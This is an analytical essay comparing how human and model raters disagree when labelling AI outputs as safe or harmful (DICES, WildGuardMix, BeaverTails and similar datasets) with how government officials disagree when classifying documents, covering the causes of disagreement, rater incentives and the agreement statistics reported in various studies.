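Developers have shared safety labels for several years. Anthropic released data on helpfulness, harmlessness and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful outputs) in 2022. BeaverTails followed in 2023 and WildGuardMix in 2024. Later projects often reuse these datasets, so old judgements can affect new models.

AIMS allows a partial check on WildGuardMix's labels, because students relabelled some of its prompts without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old on 72.5% of these prompts. Another 15.2% were labelled safe in WildGuardMix but harmful by the students, and 12.3% were labelled harmful in WildGuardMix but safe by the students. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that automated labellers had missed disguised intentions. The relabelled prompts were the hardest ones for text classifiers, so the mismatch across all of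 WildGuardMix is probably much smaller.

When the team trained the same model on the same prompts with the students' new labels, its average F1 score on two other datasets rose slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811, so even labels with a kappa of 0.55 can evidently be an improvement.

AIMS is mainly a training set, since He and colleagues used 20,126 of its 27,819 items for training and the rest for development and testing. The Arabic prompts, the disability prompts, the phone cases and both of Appen's studies were for testing only. Mishra and colleagues used the two people's labels only to check Gemini's labels, which they then used to train and test text classifiers.

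Among AI developers, Microsoft published agreement figures in 2026 for its disability prompts, and Tencent did so with university researchers for the phone cases. Employees of NVIDIA and Adobe co-wrote the AIMS paper. None of these papers reports agreement on the labels used to train a commercial chatbot. A company's own raters might agree more often because they have longer training and more detailed rules, or less often because they see more ambiguous material.

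Disputed labels in a test set change the scores. Kim and colleagues found that 25.8% of the responses from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick were harmful when they counted only those on which both raters agreed. After the fifth rater settled the disputes, the figure was 32.0%. The harm rates for xAI's Grok-3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 also rose by about six points, so the ranking of the three models stayed the same.

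## Error, unclear rules and differing values as causes of disagreement

When two raters label the same chatbot answer differently, one of them may have made a mistake, the policy may have more than one reasonable reading, or they may hold different views about what is harmful. Oesterling and colleagues call these causes operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism, and match each with a remedy. Better training and quality checks reduce mistakes. Rewriting the policy helps if, say, it bans "offensive language" without specifying whether a history lesson may quote a slur. But if raters understand the policy and still disagree about what is harmful, the developer has to decide whose view the model should follow, or how to accommodate several. A majority vote settles all three kinds of disagreement the same way, without showing which kind occurred.

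Unclear rules and differing values are hard to separate because making a rule clearer often means taking a side. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which favours responses that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". A developer could define equality as equal treatment or as equal outcomes. Raters would probably agree more under either definition, but some would be applying a rule they thought was wrong.

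### Inferring a rater's rules from the labels

Developers could ask raters to explain every label, but this is expensive, and people often misreport their own reasons. Oesterling and colleagues instead try to work out each rater's rules from the labels alone:

1. They build a list of concepts. GPT-4o went through the BeaverTails dataset and listed words and phrases relevant to safety. The team removed near-duplicates and merged related terms, so that bullets and gunpowder became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts.
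2. They describe each text by the concepts it contains, about ten on average. A concept records only that a text mentions weapons, for instance, and not whether the mention is harmful.
3. They fit a simple model to each rater's labels. One version gives every concept a weight and adds up the weights of those present. Another learns rules such as "unsafe if the text contains A and B, or if it contains C".
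4. They compare the fitted models to find concepts or rules that one rater seems to use and another doesn't.

The version with weights is a form of logistic regression:

P(unsafe) = σ(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃)

Each c is 1 if the text contains that concept and 0 if it doesn't, and σ converts the total into a probability. No weight w can be negative, so a concept can make a text look more dangerous but never safer.

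The team first tested the method on labels from five language models. The paper's headline accuracy of over 80% holds for only some of them. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% on the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails and from 74% to 80% on WildGuardMix. The fitted models got at least 17% of a rater's BeaverTails labels wrong, while pairs of raters disagreed on only 10% to 20% of the texts, so a difference between two fitted models could easily come from a poor fit.

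Two further tests give some reassurance. In the first, the team told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the comparison recovered the planted difference, though real differences between raters are likely to be much subtler. In the second, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove whatever the fitted model had relied on, and the fitted model and the rater then gave the same label to most of the edited texts. However, some edits only added a note that the text was fictional, which shouldn't have made it any safer.

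For human labels, Oesterling and colleagues used 350 conversations from DICES, all judged by the same 123 people. They drew up a new list of concepts that included the model's behaviour, such as changing the subject, and compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some raters had judged the user's words instead of only the model's reply. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers treat judging the user's words as a mistake and the objections as signs that the policy was ambiguous.

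They also looked for differences in values by fitting models to each demographic group's majority label. In one conversation, a user claims that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot later answers warmly and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, but older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, college-educated raters objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, but those with less education labelled it safe.

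The researchers acknowledge that the method shows who disagrees about what, "but not why". A rater who marks a polite reply to an abusive user as unsafe may have misread the task or may think that politeness condones the abuse, and the label would be the same in either case. Researchers could show raters the instructions again and see who changes their answer. They could also have raters record the guideline behind each label, which *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that raters rarely do. Raters who give opposite labels but cite the same guideline probably read it differently, while those who cite different guidelines may be weighing them differently.

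Group differences are also weak evidence about values. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of toxicity labels, found that attitudes to the particular post, such as whether the rater thought it should be removed, were the only rater characteristics that predicted labels in all three splits of the data. Demographic traits were less consistent predictors. The result is a little circular, since wanting a post removed is close to calling it toxic, but it is a reason not to infer a person's values from their age or education.

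### The same causes among officials

Officials' disagreements have similar causes. The State Department's database listed some classified cables as Unclassified by mistake. The attorneys who disagreed about talking points in the Clinton papers were applying unsettled law. When the CIA overrules the State Department's approval of a release, the two agencies may be protecting different interests, such as the CIA's sources and the State Department's relations with other governments.

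Among officials too, it can be hard to tell an unclear rule from a difference in values. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* mentions a 1966 account in which NASA counted economic and political factors as part of national security. In *Cole v. Young*, a case about dismissing government employees, the Supreme Court had limited the term to activities directly connected with the nation's safety. If a NASA official and a military official disagreed about a document with economic value, they might be reading "national security" differently or care about different things. A stricter definition would settle the disagreement by excluding what one of them cares about.

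A remedy can work without showing what caused the disagreement. The State Department's reminder to its cable reviewers would have corrected a misunderstanding of the policy, but it might also have led reviewers who understood the policy and disliked it to comply.

### Missing context and the passage of time

Officials can also disagree because they know different facts. Under Defense Department rules from 1986, which *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* quotes, officials had to consider whether it was already known that the United States had the information. An official who has seen the information in a foreign newspaper may leave a document open that a colleague would classify. Neither has misapplied the rule, so the cause isn't clearly error, unclear rules or differing values.

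Safety ratings also depend on what the rater knows about the user. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had OpenAI's o3 model rate health and financial advice from three chatbots, with and without a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the same advice scored about 5 out of 7 ("safe") without the profile and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. For users with few vulnerabilities, the profile left the score unchanged or raised it slightly. Adding a few details about the user to the question didn't fully close the gap, even when professionals had picked the details most relevant to safety. The researchers had not checked o3's scores against a large set of human ratings. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) gives examples from real conversations in which the safety score fell from the top of the scale to the bottom once the judge had the user's profile.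 Some of the advice was reasonable in general but medically wrong for that person.

Those results show how much a missing fact can change a judgement, but they don't show that missing facts make raters disagree. One official may have read an informant's file that another has never seen, whereas two raters normally see the same text. If both imagine an average user, they will agree but both be wrong about a vulnerable one. They disagree when they guess differently about what is missing. That seems to have happened in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images. Average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.74 for one broad group of tasks but only 0.63 for malicious image editing, a task within that group. The researchers explain that the harmful purpose of an edit was sometimes hard to see from the edited picture alone.

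The passage of time can also make raters disagree, though probably less than it does officials. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* describes secrecy about a technical breakthrough as a way to buy "lead time", which runs out once an adversary catches up. Some AI outputs also become less dangerous with time. Instructions for attacking a software flaw matter much less after most users have installed the fix, so raters working a year apart could reasonably label them differently. Platform rules change too, and *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which presents a set of labelled posts from the social network Bluesky, warns that anyone training on its labels would have to allow for such changes. But a rule change can make a text more or less acceptable, while secrets mostly become less sensitive. Raters who label the same dataset tend to work at about the same time,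 so ageing probably explains little of their disagreement.

### How much the rules leave open

Raters need discretion when principles conflict or don't apply. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in two datasets where people had chosen the better of two chatbot responses. They took 21 principles from an earlier public consultation and had GPT-4o decide whether each principle favoured one response, and which. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. For example, a principle about being helpful might favour "Take an aspirin", while one about referring people to experts favours "See a doctor". On the other pairs, all the principles that applied favoured the same response, or no principle favoured one over the other.

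When the principles agreed on the better response, people still chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's dataset and in 14% to 20% in one from Peking University, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is probably too strong. The raters had not been told to follow these principles, and Anthropic had largely let its raters use their own intuitions about harm. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some principles. When it chose between the responses, it went against the principles' consensus less than 1% of the time, but that consensus came from its own judgements. The 28.9% therefore reflects raters' values and any errors by GPT-4o, as well as raters' mistakes.

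*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. Five language models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule separately. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. One of the rules that produced the most disagreement required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". It is hard to see how this applies to most of what people ask a chatbot.

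The team then had a program reword five rules to reduce disagreement. To measure the effect, the team gave one model twelve strategies for reading a rule, such as narrowly or broadly, and calculated the entropy of the twelve answers. Entropy here is 0 if all the answers match and 1 if they split evenly. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. After the program changed this to "not promote or condone", average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But a soup recipe satisfies the new rule and breaks a literal reading of the old one, because it doesn't oppose cruelty. The program seems to have made the answers more consistent partly by making the rule less demanding, and whether a chatbot should actively oppose cruelty is a question of values.

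Disagreement can also help developers find faulty rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote requests in which two values conflict. In one, a user about to face a company board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Three language models graded the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules. Fleiss' kappa among the graders was only 0.42, largely because they interpreted the rules differently. They would probably have disagreed less about ordinary requests.

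When the five models' answers to a request were very different, the graders faulted all five by majority vote 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% when the answers were similar. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of conflicting rules, since if five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them.

### Whether clearer rules raise agreement

The best direct evidence comes from an experiment on hate speech. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Only the instructions differed:

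| Instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Base rates don't explain the gap, since the agreement expected by chance is 67% to 71% in every group. The short definition made no clear difference, and people who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those giving their personal view. Obama's executive order also defines each level of classification in a single sentence. If officials respond to instructions as these raters did, such definitions would increase agreement very little, while a detailed classification guide could increase it a lot.

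The experiment doesn't show that unclear rules caused the original disagreement. Clear instructions can resolve a misunderstanding, but they can also hide a difference in values. The people given detailed guidelines may have applied someone else's view of hate speech while keeping their own.

Disagreement can persist after rules are made more detailed. The two people who labelled the Bluesky posts disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample. They settled 21 of these by discussion and improved their guidelines, but then disagreed on 120 and 163 posts in two further sets, mostly over rude, intolerant or threatening language. Those sets were harder to judge because they consisted of posts that moderators had acted on or similar ones, so the new guidelines may still have helped. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested people on images under varying written policies. A small clause could change the correct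 answer and was easy to miss, so detailed rules can replace some ambiguity with mistakes.

Matching the remedy to the cause seems to work better than applying one remedy everywhere. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) separated raters' own uncertainty about an online comment from disagreement between raters. Extra context reduced uncertainty by 25.7% for the tenth of comments that left individual raters most uncertain. Guidelines written after a group discussion reduced disagreement by 11.2% for the tenth that divided raters most. Adding context to every comment raised disagreement by 3.5%, perhaps because people had more to interpret. In a simulation that gave each comment the remedy that seemed to fit it, uncertainty and disagreement both fell among the treated comments, but the improvement across all comments was not statistically significant.

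### Noise to remove or information to keep

Many teams treat disagreement as noise. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three safety experts discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed on all of them. The paper reports a kappa of 0.74 on items where each expert had initially chosen a different label. Those initial labels contain no agreement, so the 0.74 presumably describes the experts' labels after discussion and is little evidence of how often they would agree independently.

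A single label is useful because a filter must either block an answer or let it through, just as an archive must release a page or withhold it. Pooling raters' labels by majority vote also removes most random mistakes. If five raters each make an independent mistake 10% of the time, their majority is wrong on fewer than 1% of items. Pooling doesn't help in the same way when raters differ in their values. If 40% of people consider an answer harmful, adding raters only makes it more certain that the final label will be "safe".

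*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with people across 14 studies and found that the models mostly disagreed with human labels on texts that people also disagreed about. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text or the instructions. Random errors would have been spread more evenly across the texts. But the pattern is equally consistent with differing values, since a controversial text could also divide both people and models.

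Röttger and colleagues think the way a dataset handles disagreement should depend on what its labels are for. A company that wants a filter to enforce its policy should treat disagreement as a fault in the guidelines or in how raters applied them. A researcher studying what people find hateful should keep the disagreement in the data, and would need dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to represent a population. They criticise datasets whose creators never choose between these approaches, because the labels then represent neither a single policy nor a range of views.

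Anyone who keeps every label assumes that each one expresses a real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. The researchers cite a 1964 study in which many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no settled view. Raters may do the same with unfamiliar moral questions, which would be a fourth cause of disagreement. When the researchers dropped the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Dropping raters at random would also have changed some verdicts, so 18.6% isn't the share of labels that were wrong.

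Asking people the same question twice can reveal this kind of inconsistency. The official who blacked out different words on two copies of the same email was accidentally tested this way. But two people who each answer consistently may still interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both would be consistent, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values although it came from an undefined word.

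## How officials, experts, paid raters and models differ as judges

An American official who classifies documents has to train every year and may know facts about a document that aren't in its text. A rater of chatbot answers might be a contractor who spends two minutes on each conversation, a student doing coursework, or a language model. These differences could change how often judges disagree even if they all followed the same rule.

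| | Officials who classify | Safety experts | Paid raters and students | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | A superior gives them authority in writing | Company staff who may also write the rules | Contractors, online recruits or students | The researcher picks a model |
| Training | Every year | Seldom reported | From two example prompts to an hour or so | General training, then written instructions |
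| Context | Files and colleagues, within secrecy rules | The text and knowledge of the policy | Usually only the text | Usually only the text |
| Time per item | Perhaps a minute per page for old records | Seldom reported | About two minutes per conversation in DICES | Seconds |
| Penalty for missing a danger | Anything up to prosecution | Seldom reported | Exclusion for careless work | None |
| Penalty for a false alarm | Sanctions on paper, hardly any in practice | Seldom reported | Exclusion for careless work | None |
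| Rule for doubt | Don't classify, or choose the lower level | Colleagues check the label | An "unsure" option or a rule set by researchers | An "ambiguous" option, if the instructions include one |

### Selection and training

Goitein (2023, *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*) told a Senate committee that 1,491 officials could make original classification decisions as of 2021. More than four million people have security clearances and may have to do derivative classification. Obama's order, reproduced on the White House's *21st Century Government* page, requires original classifiers to train every calendar year and derivative classifiers every two years. Both courses must cover how to avoid classifying too much. Anyone who misses the training loses the authority to classify or mark documents until they complete it, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

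Training doesn't remove the need for judgement. A 2005 State Department guide, which Goitein quotes, told staff to classify information about certain international disputes if its release might revive controversy or "inflame emotions". Two people using this guide could easily disagree about what to classify.

Researchers choose raters in different ways. For DICES, a Google-led dataset of rated chatbot conversations, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) sought about 120 American paid contractors, spread evenly across twelve combinations of age group and ethnicity. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026, *PluriHarms*) recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. They gave these raters one example for each end of a 100-point harm scale and told them to use their own values for everything in between.

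Six students labelled the AIMS prompts for Ferrao and colleagues as coursework, about 320 prompts each. Text classifiers had scored how likely each prompt was to be harmful, and each student worked mainly on a different range of scores. A student who labelled more prompts harmful than the others did may therefore just have received more harmful prompts.

### Time

The Public Interest Declassification Board estimated in 2012 that one full-time employee could review ten four-drawer filing cabinets of records a year. If a cabinet holds around 10,000 pages and the employee works 1,800 hours, that allows about 65 seconds per page. At that rate, one intelligence agency would need two million employees to review the data it produced every 18 months.

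According to Goitein, agencies often save time by ending their review of a document as soon as they find one word exempt from release. The whole document then stays classified until the next review, usually 25 years later. Two reviewers who disagree about a single word can therefore reach opposite decisions about a long document.

In DICES, raters spent a median of 120 seconds on each conversation. The American raters answered 17 questions about each one, so they spent about seven seconds per question, including the time to read the conversation.

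Haste can raise or lower agreement between judges. Goitein cites a study in which former officials from the Defense Secretary's office admitted that they classified virtually all of their preliminary policy papers because they had so little time. Two officials with that habit would agree almost perfectly, while two hurried raters who clicked at random would agree only by chance.

### What a mistake costs the judge

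Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that releasing a document would do damage. A harmful release would cost the official L in penalties, and needless secrecy would cost O. Protecting the document is the safer choice for the official when

p × L > (1 − p) × O, or p > O / (O + L).

If the penalties for a harmful release and for needless secrecy are equal, the official protects anything more likely than not to do damage. If the penalty for a harmful release is 99 times as large, the threshold drops to 1%. If needless secrecy carries no penalty, the official protects anything that poses any risk.

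Goitein argues that American officials are close to the last case. Under the order, anyone who negligently classifies information that should be open can face penalties including suspension without pay and dismissal. But she found no sign that anyone had ever lost their job or their authority to classify for this reason. Agencies have no regular way of finding out who classifies too much, while officials who fail to protect sensitive information face harsh penalties. A Defense Department committee described the same imbalance in 1956.

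Officials have other reasons besides penalties to lean towards secrecy. A classified document is more likely to reach the top of a busy superior's pile, and classification can keep critics, rival agencies or the public from learning about a plan. Goitein works for the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that wants less secrecy, and much of her evidence is former officials' recollections. The officials she quotes differ widely on the size of the problem. One from the Reagan administration thought only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets, while one from the George W. Bush administration put overclassification at 50%.

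Fear of punishment pushes all officials towards secrecy, so it probably makes them agree more often without making them more accurate. Rivalry between agencies could make them agree less often, since an agency that wants to guard its own information gains nothing from guarding another's.

Paid raters face a different pressure, because they can be excluded as unreliable. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) excluded 31 raters in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, an analysis of the DICES ratings. They looked for people who worked unusually fast or slowly, repeatedly gave the same answer, or disagreed with other raters unusually often. None of these tests penalizes false alarms more than missed dangers. But excluding people who often disagree raises measured agreement, and some of those people may sincerely hold an unusual view. The researchers reduced that risk by checking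 suspects' answers by hand before removing anyone.

### What to do when in doubt

A Department of State regulation, in a 2001 printing, required officials who had reasonable doubt about whether to classify information to treat it as Confidential until someone with original classification authority decided. If they were unsure which level applied, they had to use the higher one in the meantime. The decision was due within 30 days.

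Obama's order reverses both defaults, so officials with significant doubt about whether to classify something leave it unclassified, and those with significant doubt about the level choose the lower one. This changes which officials agree. Suppose one official is sure that a cable needs protection, another is sure it doesn't, and a third can't decide. The third would protect the cable under the older rule, at least for a month, and so agree with the first, but would leave it unclassified under Obama's order and agree with the second.

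The rule against classifying information in cases of significant doubt predates the Obama administration. Bill Clinton's 1995 order included it when first issued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. The State Department's regulation therefore seems to have contradicted the President's order for about six years. During that time, two officials could have treated the same doubtful cable in opposite ways, one following the regulation and the other the order.

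Obama's order still has a version of "protect until decided". A person without original classification authority who writes something they think should be classified must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Nobody can sue to enforce the rule against classifying when in doubt. An official who fears punishment for a leak has little reason to admit doubt.

Researchers who collect safety labels set their own rules. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two doctoral researchers discussed chatbot answers they found ambiguous and then labelled them non-harmful. They called this the conservative choice, though a cautious official would probably use that word for labelling them harmful. Fewer than 1% of answers were ambiguous, so the rule can't have changed the results much.

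The DICES rule, by contrast, leans toward "unsafe". If a rater answered "yes" to even one of the 16 safety questions, the researchers counted the conversation as unsafe for that rater. A rater who mistakenly answered "yes" 2% of the time, independently on each question, would therefore label 28% of safe conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶).

### Students with the experts' manual

In a small British experiment, novices judged documents differently from experts despite having the same instructions. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, in *How Sensitivity Classification Effectiveness Impacts Reviewers in Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019), recruited eight university students whose main subject was politics or international law. The students had an hour of training with the manual that expert reviewers used, and discussed eight practice documents with the study's coordinator. They then looked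 for information about international relations or private individuals in 60 real government documents that expert reviewers from government departments had already judged.

Each student reviewed three batches of 20 documents, of which the experts considered five sensitive. One batch came without advice. In the other two, a panel above each document showed a prediction of whether it was sensitive. The researchers had set the predictions to be moderately accurate in one of these batches and to match the experts' judgments exactly in the other.

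| Predictions shown | Balanced accuracy of predictions | Students' balanced accuracy | Words read per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 151 |
| Moderately accurate | 0.70 | 0.69 | 260 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.80 | 244 |

Without predictions, the students did no better than guessing, despite the manual and their studies. The experts may have relied on knowledge that wasn't in the manual, such as which foreign relationships were delicate, or an hour may have been too short to learn the manual.

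Experts also disagree, so a perfect score was not a realistic target. If two judges call the same share of documents sensitive, the balanced accuracy of one against the other is (1 + κ) / 2. Pairs of assessors in the team's 2014 study had a κ of 0.55, so a second assessor with that level of agreement would have scored about 0.78 here. The unaided students scored far below that, and those given perfect predictions scored close to it.

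The students' judgments moved closer to the program's when they saw its predictions. With moderately accurate predictions, their average score was almost the same as the program's, and they read 72% faster than without help. But none of the eight agreed with every prediction in the batch with perfect predictions, where copying them all would have given a score of 1.00. If students had copied some predictions and guessed on the rest, they would have had to copy 95% of the moderately accurate ones but only 60% of the perfect ones. That seems unlikely unless they could tell the two apart, so they were probably combining the predictions with their own reading, or chance affected the scores.

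Chance could easily have affected the results, because there were only eight students and five sensitive documents per batch. Classifying one more sensitive document correctly raised a student's balanced accuracy by ten percentage points. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the second only narrowly (p = 0.002 and p = 0.04). Every student also seems to have judged the same 20 documents without predictions, so the students may have scored 0.50 on them partly because that batch was hard.

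McDonald and colleagues suggest that governments could hire cheaper, less experienced reviewers, give them predictions, and save experts for risky or disputed records. This would speed up reviews, but the moderately accurate program missed two of every five sensitive documents, and reviewers who rely on it will tend to miss the same ones. Agreement between two such reviewers is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two people who judged independently.

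### Age, gender, ethnicity and country

Aroyo and colleagues designed the DICES dataset to measure differences between groups of raters. People had tried to provoke a chatbot in conversations of up to five turns, and the raters judged its last reply. The first part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States. In the second part, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. The team later removed 13 raters from the first part and 19 from the second.

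Homan and colleagues analysed both parts together, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. They used a statistical model that allows for some raters being stricter than others and some conversations being worse than others. Without this, a few strict raters could make their whole group look strict.

In one conversation, the user writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The gaps were smaller between raters from Generation X or older (67%) and Generation Z (55%), and between women (61%) and men (55%). The researchers chose this example to illustrate disagreement, so gaps this large may not be typical. Even here, ethnicity would often be a poor guide to a rater's answer, because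 30% of Black raters didn't call the reply unsafe and 36% of White raters did.

Across all the conversations, combinations of traits affected ratings, and the combined effect of ethnicity and gender was particularly strong for South Asian and East Asian women. Raters of every ethnicity responded to how harmful a conversation was, but South Asian and Indigenous raters responded more strongly. The Indigenous result rests on only ten people. Most South Asian raters probably lived in India, so their results may partly reflect differences between countries.

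Newer studies also find group differences, but not always in the same direction. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters judged how toxic a text was to a particular group. Compared with members of the group, outsiders saw less toxicity in texts about Asian people but more in texts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. The researchers suggest that Americans outside those last three groups may have become especially alert to such content.

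Gender differences look more consistent. Women gave higher average harm scores than men in *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, and in Li and colleagues' study of 150 prompts. In Li and colleagues' study, people with less education, more conservative politics or more experience of toxicity online also saw more harm.

Li and colleagues found that raters' demographic and psychological traits together accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the model also included combinations of traits. Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved harm to children, accounted for 27%. The comparison is a little unfair, because a rater's traits can't explain why one prompt is worse than another. But even after setting aside the 27%, traits without combinations explain only about 3% of the remaining variation. Most disagreement was therefore between people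 with similar measured traits, or came from how individual raters reacted to particular prompts.

Choosing a more diverse panel may still change the majority label on some texts. No comparable data seem to exist for officials. An agency that hires people with similar careers and views might get more agreement, as might a company whose raters resemble one another, but neither would learn how the people it excluded would have judged.

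### Experts and crowds

Each of the 350 conversations in the second part of DICES also has a label from one of Google's trust and safety experts, which a pool of five experts then verified. This label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

The crowd was more lenient than the experts, even though a single "yes" was enough to count a rater as calling a conversation unsafe. The experts may have been stricter because they came from the team that writes the raters' guidelines, so they would have known exactly what the company wanted to prohibit. Most raters would have had to work this out from the questions. The experts may also have noticed dangers that ordinary users would miss.

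The 34% figure shouldn't be applied to everyday chatbot use, because the researchers picked provocative conversations and balanced the sample between safe and unsafe labels. It also doesn't measure how often the crowd was wrong, since the better label depends on what the company wants to use it for.

The British students disagreed with experts far more than this crowd disagreed with Google's experts, at least before the students saw predictions. But McDonald and colleagues averaged the scores of individual students, whereas the crowd's judgment was a majority vote of about a hundred people, which removes most individual mistakes. A single DICES rater would probably have matched the experts less often than the majority did.

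### Language models as raters

Models disagree with each other even though they don't tire of reading harmful text and no one can threaten their careers. Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of texts from BeaverTails, including some pairs from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and its smaller version. The researchers cite earlier work in which models disagreed less than people did on safety tasks, and they estimate that relabelling all of BeaverTails with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. The five models they tested are old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may agree more.

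Models can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), GPT-4o judged 60,000 chatbot responses in twelve South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual people checked 3,000 of them. Kappa was 0.64 between GPT-4o and the people, and 0.67 among the people on a subset. The people's guidelines closely followed GPT-4o's instructions, which probably raised agreement. The paper also gives 0.67 as the weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the people, so one of the two 0.67 figures may be a mistake.

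High agreement among models can be misleading if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models label texts as safe or unsafe, and each is wrong about 10% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of texts (0.9² + 0.1²). If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every text but are still wrong about 10% of them. Adding more models with those mistakes to a panel wouldn't lower the error rate.

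Models may share mistakes because developers train them on overlapping text and often reuse the same safety datasets. If raters of an influential dataset routinely marked harmless questions about medication as dangerous, several models could learn to do the same. Officials who attend the same course and follow the same guide can also share mistakes, but their different postings and experience might give them more chances to notice them.

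Oesterling and colleagues found that models from the same developer can disagree, but they didn't measure whether the models' mistakes overlapped. Measuring that requires texts whose labels people have carefully checked. If two models are each wrong on 10% of those texts and their mistakes are unrelated, both should be wrong on about 1%. An overlap of 5% would mean that much of their agreement came from shared mistakes or from texts that were hard for both. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing models with similar and dissimilar training.

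## Testing whether one disagreement predicts the other

Disagreement among officials could predict how much raters disagree, the pattern of their disagreement, or which items they disagree on. Published figures allow a weak test of the amount and a partial test of the pattern. Nobody has tested whether it predicts the items, because no published study appears to have given officials and safety raters the same texts.

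### Level

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports rater agreement on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which developers have used for years. Annotators relabelled 400 items as acceptable, unhelpful or harmful. The two sets of labels contained almost the same number of harmful items (162 and 170), but kappa was only 0.50, so the annotators disagreed on roughly three items in ten.

The table lists this figure with the main ones for government records and AI outputs. The last column gives Gwet's AC1 where the published counts allow an estimate, because AC1 is less affected by rare labels.

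| Material | Study | κ or α | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cables, program against reviewers | Stehle and colleagues | 0.90, then 0.57 | 0.99 or higher |
| Clinton White House papers | Baron and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| British records, two judges | McDonald and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| British records, four judges | McDonald and colleagues | 0.44 | – |
| Arabic prompts | Abdelnasser and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.92 |
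| Answers to adversarial prompts | Van Doren and Ford | 0.80 | – |
| Phone agents' actions | Tang and colleagues | 0.78 | – |
| Requests with images | He and colleagues | 0.76 | – |
| Chatbot responses | Mishra and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Borderline prompts | Ferrao and colleagues | 0.55 | – |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness data | *Beyond the Safety Bundle* | 0.50 | – |
| Responses about disability | Kim and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.55 |
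| Claude Sonnet 3.5's answers | Ford and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.96 (AC2) |

The ranges for officials and raters overlap, but the rater figures run from 0.28 to 0.82, so almost any plausible figure for officials would have fallen within that range. In Kim and colleagues' study alone, agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.72, which covers every kappa from the independent reviews of government records. Those kappas come from only two studies, and neither asked reviewers to assign security classifications.

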